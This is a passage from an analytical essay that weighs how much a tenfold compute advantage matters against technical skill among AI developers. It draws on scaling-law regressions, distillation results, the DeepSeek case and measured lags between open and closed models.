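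METR's task lengths, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, provide a rough check on the formula. At that rate, the 2.8-fold difference that tenfold compute makes with methods fixed is one and a half doublings, or between 10 and 11 months. A fivefold difference is about 16 months. Both results are close to the formula's, but the fivefold estimate and the doubling time come from the same METR data, which partly explains their agreement. Ho and colleagues infer a recent doubling time of around five months, which would shorten the delays to roughly 8 and 12 months.

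The formula assumes steady growth, but growth may slow. Part of the past increase came from training runs getting 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which making them longer would stop making economic sense. Unless developers add chips faster to compensate, compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would take 22 months to reach the leader's current level instead of 17.

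How fast methods improve is even less certain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Across that range, a developer with the latest methods but a tenth of the leader's compute could be 5 to 12 months behind.

A follower may also lack the latest methods because it lacks compute. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, developers find better methods by running experiments, which require chips. They cite estimates of how much OpenAI's progress depends on compute and how much on staff. Under those estimates, a developer with ten times the compute and the same number of researchers would eventually have methods about twice as efficient, which turns a tenfold gap into a twentyfold effective one. If progress depended on compute alone, the effective gap would approach ninetyfold. Both calculations assume that neither developer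 learns from the other. In practice ideas spread, so the true effect should be smaller.

### Whether there is a threshold

None of these estimates shows a jump at any particular gap. If methods stay the same, a slope of 0.79 means a model needs about 370,000 times more compute to go from 10 to 90 percent on MMLU-Pro, so even a hundredfold gap covers well under half of that climb.

The absence of a jump is partly an assumption, however, because Mertens and colleagues and Ho and colleagues both fitted smooth S-shaped curves, which could not have shown one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried other shapes as well in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed. They fitted an S-shaped curve, a staircase, a more flexible curve and a flat line to one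 period's models and tested each on the next period's. The S-shaped curve missed its target by 2.2 percentage points on average, the flexible curve by 2.4, the staircase by 2.8 and the flat line by 3.6. The differences are small, but neither the staircase nor the flexible curve predicted better than the S-shaped curve.

A threshold could still arise from something other than the curve. A compute advantage might begin to matter when it outweighs the other differences between rivals, which is close to what Nesov's comparison with technical brilliance implies. Those differences can be large. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

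Suppose efficiency varies this much and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If two equally skilled developers each release one model, the developer with three times the compute has the better one about 70 percent of the time. That rises to about 87 percent with ten times the compute and about 99 percent with a hundred times. These results are surprisingly close to Nesov's grades, but the probability rises smoothly with compute, so someone has to choose the point at which an advantage "matters".

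These odds also depend on how varied the models are. The spread of 41 probably includes small and specialised models, and rival flagships are likely to be more alike. If the spread were 6.4, the square root of 41, a developer with three times the compute would win about 86 percent of the time. Whether a threefold advantage "doesn't matter" therefore depends on how unpredictable training is, which could change as developers get better at it.

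Tasks with a pass mark create thresholds. Suppose customers will hand over a job that takes a person 20 hours only if a model completes such jobs at least half the time. A threefold compute gap can then decide who gets the work. If the leader's model can manage 24-hour tasks, it qualifies, but a rival with a third of the compute manages only about 15 hours, based on the slope from Whitfill and colleagues, and does not. If the leader's model can manage 100-hour tasks, a rival with a third of the compute reaches about 61 hours and one with a tenth about 35, so both qualify and only a rival with a hundredth fails.

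A pass mark is therefore a poor basis for a rule about ratios. Reaching it takes a certain amount of effective compute, so the same ratio between developers can be decisive one year and irrelevant the next. Across thousands of jobs of different lengths, the separate thresholds add up to a smooth increase in the amount of work a model can do. The number of FLOP needed to reach a mark can also change over time. Zhang and colleagues found that the best scores for a given amount of compute were fairly stable on four of six benchmarks but kept rising in mathematics. A developer with too little compute for a mathematical task today may be able to do it later with the same amount.

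The question then is who reaches a pass mark first, which matters most in a race with a lasting prize. Nesov made his remark in a discussion of such a race, to superintelligence. Real developers start their runs at different times and lose months to failed experiments, so a small compute advantage may not decide who comes first. Between otherwise identical developers, any advantage would matter if coming first by a day were enough. With shared methods, a threefold gap amounts to about 5 months, which is shorter than a nine-month training run, and a rival can make it up by starting earlier. A hundredfold gap amounts to 20 months, which is much harder to make up this way.

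The calculation changes if AI systems take over AI research, because the leader could then pull away before the follower automates its own research. Redwood Research guesses that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after full automation. If that growth were steady, a leader with a ten-month head start would have about 100,000 times as much effective compute as its rival by the time the rival automated its research. A threefold gap, which gives a five-month head start, would become a lead of nearly 300 times. Nesov's lowest grade would then be badly wrong.

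That result depends on a guess that Redwood calls speculative, and on the follower learning nothing from the leader. It also depends on whether automated researchers can make progress without a matching increase in chips for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume that they cannot. In their model, experimental compute determines how fast developers find new methods, so two developers whose compute grows equally fast keep the same ratio between them, and a threefold gap remains small.

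## How much technical skill is worth in compute

Under Nesov's rule, a tenfold compute advantage equals the difference between a brilliant team and an ordinary one. Checking this requires removing the effect of compute from the scores of different developers' models and converting the remaining differences into compute. Mertens and colleagues did this for the same 809 models that gave the slope of 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute.

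### Differences between developers

Their regression breaks a model's MMLU-Pro score, in log-odds, into a sum:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

C is the training compute. The period term is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures methods that the whole field shares. The developer term is the same for all of one company's models and represents the company's "secret sauce", such as private methods, better data or better engineering. The model term captures whatever the other terms don't explain. Ten large developers each have their own term, and the others fall into three groups based on the size of their models.

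To convert an effect into compute, one asks how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount:

compute factor = 10^(effect / 0.79)

OpenAI's term, for example, is 0.805 higher than that of small developers. Dividing this difference by the slope gives 1.02 orders of magnitude, so OpenAI's models score as well as a small developer's models trained with about 10.5 times as much compute.

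By this measure, shared methods improved 7.5-fold between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Some developers are up to 61 times as efficient as others, mainly in building smaller models. Applying the same conversion to the model term gives the 41-fold spread among one company's own models.

These factors do not show how much each term contributes to the differences across the whole sample. The terms overlap, since rich developers tend to train large models, and how much one term appears to explain depends on which others are already in the regression. Mertens and colleagues therefore used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the terms in every possible order and averages how much each improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores. Another 47 percent is unexplained and counts as model effects,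 which leaves about a fifth for developers and periods together. The developers' share is 14 to 18 percent in the headline result, but it reaches 34 percent when the comparison covers only major developers' models from the same half of the size range, which are closer in compute.

Nesov's rule concerns companies near the frontier, but the 61-fold figure compares Nvidia with small developers, many of them non-profits. The table below therefore converts the published coefficients into compute factors for better-matched rivals. The last column comes from a separate regression on the 61 larger models of major developers, which has a slope of only 0.47.

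| Developer | All models, relative to small developers | All models, relative to Meta | Larger models, relative to Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 6.2 | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | 1.8 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 10.5 | 2.2 | 31 |
| xAI | 13 | 2.8 | 52 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 13 | 9.5 |

In the full sample, xAI is 2.8 times as efficient as Meta, well short of a factor of ten, but among larger models it is 52 times as efficient. Part of the change is arithmetic, because when extra compute raises scores less, the same difference in skill is worth more compute. A gap of 0.4 in log-odds is worth a factor of 3.2 in compute when the slope of scores against compute is 0.79, and a factor of 7.1 when the slope is 0.47.

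Neither set of estimates is precise enough to settle the question. Even if the slope were known exactly, the 95 percent range for OpenAI's advantage over small developers would run from 0.2 to about 550. Nvidia has the highest developer effect in the full sample but the lowest among larger models. The estimate for larger models makes Nvidia about 22,000 times less efficient than Meta, which cannot be a sensible measure of the skill of Nvidia's engineers.

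The spread in efficiency among a company's own models gives a rougher but perhaps more useful estimate of what skill is worth. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic axis, the best tenth of a company's models are at least 6.4 times as efficient as its typical model, and about one in 18 is at least ten times as efficient. Developers can therefore achieve a tenfold gain, but a company that does so once may not do it again. Some of the spread also comes from specialised models rather than skill.

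### Compute's share at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues also found that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. They concluded that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute.

The figure comes from two models, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was the best in the first period, and GPT-4.5, which was the best in the last. GPT-4.5's estimated training compute was about 5,000 times larger. Compute's estimated share of performance was 77 percent for Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared methods 0.7, and the change of developer from Meta to OpenAI 0.3. The model term subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

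No other factor in the sample could have had as large an effect as the 5,000-fold increase in compute. Two rivals at the same date differ far less in compute. A tenfold gap gives the leader an advantage of 0.79 in log-odds, barely more than the field gained from shared methods over the whole sample. The difference between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency within the same company is larger, at 1.27. A follower with a tenth of the compute could therefore win if its model turned out to be efficient and the leader's did not. The 80 to 90 percent figure explains why the best models improved so much over two years, but it is of little use for predicting which of two competing companies will be ahead.

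The loss of 1.3 is also suspicious. It is equivalent to wasting a factor of 44 in compute, and the compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is probably too high. If the true figure were an eighth of the estimate, which would match the largest run Epoch AI has listed, and the slope were unchanged, compute's contribution would fall to 2.2 and the model's loss to 0.6. Compute would still contribute most, but GPT-4.5 would look less wasteful.

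Mertens and colleagues repeated the comparison without the 16 models whose compute they had taken from LifeArchitect.ai. That made DeepSeek V3 the best recent model, and compute still made the largest contribution, 1.5, compared with 0.7 for shared methods. However, the four contributions add up to 1.2, while the two models' scores differ by 1.8 and the published total is 2.5. There must be an error somewhere in these figures, which weakens the check.

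The compute figure for DeepSeek V3 is a bigger problem. The study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP is consistent with counting all 671 billion of the model's parameters, but the model uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting only those gives about 10^24.5 FLOP, roughly four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Compute's contribution then drops to about 0.5, from above that of shared methods to below it. A single correction should not overturn a regression on hundreds of models, but this one affects the only frontier comparison that avoids guesses about closed models.

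### What the estimates count as skill

The developer term includes any advantage that a company's models share, such as distillation, whether or not it comes from talent. In the study, the smallest model from a major developer to reach 15 percent on MMLU-Pro was Nvidia's Minitron 4B. It used a fiftieth of the compute of Google's Flan UL2, which had passed that mark in early 2023. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training what was left on the larger model's outputs. The 10^21.4 FLOP listed for Minitron appears to cover only that last stage, which probably helps explain why Nvidia ranks first among developers.

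Results also depend on the test. When Mertens and colleagues used MATH Level 5, compute's share at the frontier was about 75 percent, shared methods had improved 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the spread within companies was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. They suspect that some developers had worked specifically on mathematics. Concentrating on one subject can greatly improve a company's results on that subject without making it much better in general.

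Much of the remaining advantage may come from data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argued, mainly from his own experience, that a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models with seven public recipes and seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe means the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and similar choices. Matching the 2019 score on a set of fairly easy tests took 12 times less compute with the newest data and 3.7 times less with the newest recipe.

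Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about two million times less than Nesov's estimate for GPT-4. They doubt that better data matters as much for big models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and need more text than strict filtering leaves. They also think new recipes were valuable mainly because they let developers train large models without the run breaking down, a benefit that cannot appear in small runs.

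If data is most of the advantage, then money can buy part of what looks like technical skill. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on practice environments for reinforcement learning. A small developer cannot match that with cleverness alone, and in a comparison of final scores, the leader's purchases would count as skill.

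The sample also ends in March 2025. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models to it, they found that frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale. Reasoning training has since become the clearest example of a method replacing a large amount of compute.

### A tenfold gain inside one company

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about half a year after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5, the better model, took less compute for its final training run. OpenAI has not published either figure, but Epoch considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less. Both models came from the same company, so the comparison avoids some of the difficulty of separating one team's skill from another's.

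Around September 2024, developers learned to scale up reasoning training. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. For example, a developer could match a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The factor of ten is rough because it rests on little data and varies between benchmarks.

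OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and obtained a better model. Epoch AI thinks time was the main obstacle. Reasoning training requires well-designed tasks and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Lower serving costs may have been another reason, though OpenAI could have reduced those by distilling a large model into a small one.

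This change in method was worth about as much compute as the brilliance Nesov describes. It did not save OpenAI compute overall, because finding out how to avoid a large training run took many small ones. OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on research and training compute in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024, so Epoch AI believes that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 did.

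The compute saving was also temporary, because it lasts only while post-training is a small part of the whole run. OpenAI did not keep the method to itself for long either, since DeepSeek appeared to catch up with o1 within months. OpenAI's lead from reasoning training was therefore much shorter-lived than the technique's value to the field.

In a second case, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims that the company's rebuilt pretraining reaches the capabilities of its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta's engineers had spent nine months changing the architecture, the optimisation and the selection of data. They calculated the saving by training a series of small models and fitting a scaling law to the results, and nobody outside Meta has checked it. Other evidence suggests that the improvement was real, whatever its exact size. The Decoder's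 *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* quotes the testing firm Artificial Analysis as saying that Meta closed the gap to the frontier in a single release, although Muse Spark still trailed GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on agentic tasks.

Some of Meta's gain came from progress across the field. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how fast methods improve, ranging from about 2.8-fold to 4-fold a year. Llama 4 Maverick was a year older than Muse Spark, so a company that only kept pace with the field would have gained a factor of three or four. The rest of Meta's tenfold gain, a factor of about three, would have come from methods it had previously failed to adopt or discover.

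At the same rates of 2.8-fold to 4-fold a year, the field takes 20 to 27 months to become ten times as efficient. To have a tenfold advantage over an up-to-date rival, a brilliant team would need to know now what everyone else will learn over about the next two years. That seems hard to achieve when people change jobs and successful ideas spread within months. A tenfold difference is more plausible when the ordinary team has fallen behind what others already know, as Meta seems to have done.

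Faster estimates of algorithmic progress make the premise easier to satisfy. Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. A tenfold lead would then equal 12 months of progress, or anywhere from 7 to 40 months across the interval. The compute needed to match an existing model's capability may fall even faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the fall at 60-fold or 16-fold a year, depending on how the trends are combined. Those rates describe followers reaching an old capability with less compute, so they are a poor guide to how far one frontier company's methods can be ahead of another's.

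All of these rates are uncertain. At least one influential estimate assumed that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which bears directly on Nesov's premise. Epoch AI calls this assumption "clearly false" and reports an argument that correcting for it could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

### Whether improvements compound

Nesov thinks that most improvements do not keep their value and multiply with later ones. If they did, a slightly better team could build up a tenfold lead over several years. He compared the usual calculation to saying that a farm grows a thousand times as much fruit because it grew ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next, and ten times as many pears the year after. Gains in compute per dollar do accumulate over many years, but on this view a skilled team has to rebuild its advantage every few years.

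A reader replied that this was reasonable in principle but might not matter much in practice, because most changes that researchers regard as improvements still help at larger scale. Examples include the Transformer, better ways of dividing compute between parameters and data, and probably reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nesov accepted that some architectural changes last, but thought their combined effect was modest. He was thinking of other gains, such as data filtering that stops helping when larger models need more text, and post-training that mainly raises benchmark scores. He also warned that apparent gains can come from careless measurement. In one published experiment, a twofold saving disappeared once the researchers finished training properly by lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters).

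The reader took estimated gains of about fourfold a year over at least three years as proof that gains can compound for that long. Nesov objected that such estimates compare old and new models indirectly. He preferred training models with old and new methods side by side on the same data, as in the comparison that found a fivefold gain over six years.

Patel and Han's experiments come close to what he asked for, and they found an even smaller gain from recipes, 3.7-fold over a similar period. Their gains from data lasted better than he might have expected, at least in small models. But the 12-fold gain from data and the 3.7-fold gain from recipes did not fully multiply, which would have made 44-fold. The newest data and recipe together improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

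Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a similar shortfall. They started from an LSTM, the usual type of network for language modelling before the Transformer, and measured the compute savings from the Transformer and a series of later refinements. Multiplying the separate savings gave 21.7, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

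Overlap between improvements makes it harder to reach a factor of ten by accumulating small discoveries. Thirteen of Amodei's 1.2-fold improvements are enough only if they multiply perfectly. If they overlapped as much as the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, thirteen would give a factor of about five, and a team would need nineteen to reach ten.

The same experiments also support the reader's side of the argument, because the benefit of the most important improvement grew with scale. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Most later refinements cut the compute needed by less than half, and their benefit changed little with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute that notable models used in 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic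 scale, the move to the Transformer and a better balance between parameters and data accounted for 88 percent of that gain. Both became public, so neither gives one developer an advantage over another today.

Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while their conclusions extend to about 10²³ FLOP, roughly a million times more compute. The study also included no experiments on data and did not cover reinforcement learning, so its results apply mainly to architecture and related choices in pretraining.

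If important methods do work better at scale, skill and compute are not interchangeable in the way Nesov's comparison suggests. Epoch AI estimates the gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer at 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer with a thirtieth of the compute would have gained about a quarter as much from the same discovery. A developer limited to small runs might also have missed the discovery, because a method that helps only in large runs can look unremarkable or even harmful in small ones.

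## How developers with a tenth of the compute stay close

Several Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders, although Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If some methods pay off only in large runs, developers with few chips should fall steadily behind unless they can compensate. Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways they could do so: inventing better methods sooner, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

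Each of these factors narrows the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than its rival, because a proportionally equal gain for both leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

### Inventing and copying methods

A shortage of compute can push a small developer towards efficiency. DeepSeek, for example, invented multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record a model keeps of the text it has already read. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the technique shrinks that record by about 93 percent and makes the model much cheaper to run. A rich developer may be slower to risk a training run on such an idea, because its runs are many times larger and a failed one wastes many times more money.

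Epoch AI still thinks rich developers probably invent faster. Testing whether a method works at scale requires chips, and OpenAI and Google produced modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies with the most chips may have had the best researchers anyway. Rich developers can also pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Pay may differ less for the most sought-after people, since Patel and colleagues repeat a claim that DeepSeek has offered promising candidates over $1.3 million.

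Copying takes fewer resources than inventing, partly because the follower already knows that it can be done. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half of AlphaFold 2's training compute, but it scored 80 percent on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Reasoning models spread even faster. Epoch has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

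However, leaders copy too, and Patel and colleagues expected Western developers to adopt DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. Copying has not freed followers from doing their own research either, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap.

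### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation favours the follower much more clearly, because a leader has less to learn from weaker models. The follower asks a stronger model questions and trains its own model on the answers. Strictly, distillation means training on the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible next token. A follower that buys access to a model usually sees only the finished text, which carries less information.

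DeepSeek published a test of how much ability survives distillation. It distilled its reasoning model R1 into several sizes of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compares the results on the MATH problems, GPQA Diamond, and AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
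|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model, with about a fifth of R1's active parameters, achieves 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only around 70 percent of its scores on the other two tests. The smallest model scores 34 percent on GPQA, where guessing among four answers would give 25 percent. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score severalfold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. A developer could therefore pick a benchmark on which distillation seems to close a tenfold compute gap.

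Sources disagree about how DeepSeek used R1 to train the Qwen models. Epoch AI writes that the models learned from R1's full probabilities, whereas Patel and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning on 800,000 samples of R1's output. If the second account is right, the results are a better guide to what a rival could achieve with access only to a model's text.

Evidence on broader ability is limited. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but other improvements also contributed. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to its smaller relative GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the smaller model does noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test factual recall. These comparisons measure training data and voter preferences, so neither can be converted precisely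 into compute.

Distillation doesn't require an enormous amount of text. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train Qwen models contain about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and alleged that MiniMax alone had held at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert guesses, 10 million would contain 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as the Qwen models needed. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he points out that good reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which distillation doesn't replace.

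Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold but not tenfold, and that the three routes together probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage. It offers this as a weak guess and says a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could overturn it. However, the reasoning-model breakthrough came from OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.

### DeepSeek

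DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and reported that the full training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million, and the press soon described V3 as a frontier model that cost $6 million.

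The reported GPU hours are believable. At the H800's peak speed, they would supply 10²⁵ FLOP. Based on V3's active parameters, training required about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the chips needed to run at about 32 percent of peak speed, which is normal for pretraining.

It was a mistake to treat the $5.6 million cost of V3's reported training run as the cost of the model, because that figure omits staff, data, failed ideas and the experiments that produced the design. Multi-head latent attention alone took a team several months to develop. Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek's roughly 50,000 Hopper chips included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They estimate that its servers cost $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. The 10,000 H800s could have finished V3's reported run in under twelve days. But the servers last for years, and High-Flyer also uses them for trading, so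 attributing the full $1.6 billion to V3 would overstate the model's cost.

DeepSeek released R1, which added reasoning training to V3, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. R1 scored about as well as o1 on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, more speculatively, that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for the reasoning stage. If these estimates are right, DeepSeek roughly matched o1 on some tests with a tenth of the training compute.

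Patel and colleagues attribute the speed to reasoning training being new, when early gains were large and inexpensive. They expected followers to take longer once the leaders scaled it up. They also note that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, that R1 was worse than o1 in many cases, and that some of DeepSeek's training data appears to have come from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not state in its original R1 paper how much compute it used to train the model.

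Timing also explains part of V3's efficiency. V3 outperformed GPT-4o but came out seven months later. If GPT-4o took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, V3 used about a twelfth as much. Patel and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability normally falls fourfold a year, and they cite Amodei for a rate closer to tenfold. Over seven months, those rates would reduce the compute needed by a factor of two to four. The remaining factor of three to six could come from DeepSeek's skill, data from rivals' models, or error in the guess about GPT-4o.

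DeepSeek has since moved to larger models without taking the lead. Its V4 Pro, from April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. The company puts itself about three to six months behind the frontier in The Indian Express' *DeepSeek unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models*. In September, DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash, which uses 8 billion active parameters to process input and 16 billion to generate output, and began replacing V4 Pro with it. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4.1-Flash ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. But Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, describes early outside evidence that suggests good value for money more than a clear lead in intelligence.

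On 8 November, 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a post on a Chinese news site, claimed that DeepSeek had begun limited tests of the larger V4.1 Pro, which was not yet released. The evidence was one developer's private test, in which the model offered as V4 Pro solved 32 of 50 tasks, up from 24. The post's writer, not the developer, concluded from the scores that DeepSeek had changed the model. Fifty tasks are too few to show how close it is to the frontier. On 1 December, according to IT之家's *国产算力换挡提速*, DeepSeek was serving V4.1 Flash to large numbers of users on Huawei chips.

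### Why a latecomer needs less compute

The first developer to reach a capability uses the methods available at the time. A follower can use better methods that researchers have since published or leaked, train on better data, and distil from a model that already has the capability. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls every year, and published estimates of the yearly reduction range from about threefold to sixtyfold.

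Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. The low estimates mostly concern pretraining methods, while the highest describe followers catching up with an old capability. Distillation can help followers, but not the first developer to reach a capability, because no teacher model exists yet.

How fast the compute needed to reach a given score appears to fall also depends on the test. Distillation into Qwen saved far more compute on MATH than on GPQA, so a measure based on mathematics would show a much faster fall. A measure that tracks the model reaching a score with the least compute will also show a faster fall than one that tracks typical models, because it picks out specialised models and lucky runs.

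The rate of this fall largely determines how far behind a tenfold gap should put a follower. The formula used earlier for turning a gap into months gives these delays if both developers' training compute grows fivefold a year:

| Yearly fall in compute for a fixed level | Delay with a tenth of the leader's compute |
|---|---|
| None (the follower's methods are as old as its compute) | 17 months |
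| 3-fold | 10 months |
| 4-fold | 9 months |
| 10-fold | 7 months |
| 16-fold | 6 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months |

### How long the measured lag is

The best-known measured lag is shorter than any of these delays. Most of the strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, come from Chinese developers with relatively little compute. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For a tenfold compute gap to produce a four-month lag, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability would have to fall 200-fold a year.

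But four months is probably too short. The same analysis gives the average gap as 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The frontier has recently risen by 14 points a year, so 8 points would take about seven months. The two results differ because the frontier advances in jumps. An open model can match a closed model that is only a few months old while a newer closed model is already far ahead. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 only 3.4 months after GPT-5.4's release. Both scored well below the leader at the time, Claude Fable 5, which had 60 points on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

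Other measurements show a longer lag. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly on which open-weight models also lagged by about seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

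American developers have built every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023. This fits the shortened version of Nesov's claim, that a tenfold gap decides who leads, but it is less informative about his original version, which makes an exception for brilliant teams.

### Why the lag is shorter than the gap predicts

#### Benchmarks that flatter followers

According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose nine benchmarks before seeing any scores, found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro did well on familiar tests, scoring 90 percent on GPQA Diamond, against 96 for GPT-5.5, and 97 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 100. It did much worse on tests that developers could not have prepared for directly. It scored 44 percent on translating programs between languages,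 against GPT-5.5's 78, and 46 percent on a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, against 79.

CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in showing that China is behind. But it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so poor handling of the model probably doesn't explain the difference. The choice of benchmarks changed the apparent lag by six months. That is as large as the difference between the four-month lag Epoch measured and the ten-month lag expected from a tenfold compute gap when developers share methods.

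#### Training runs that differ less than fleets

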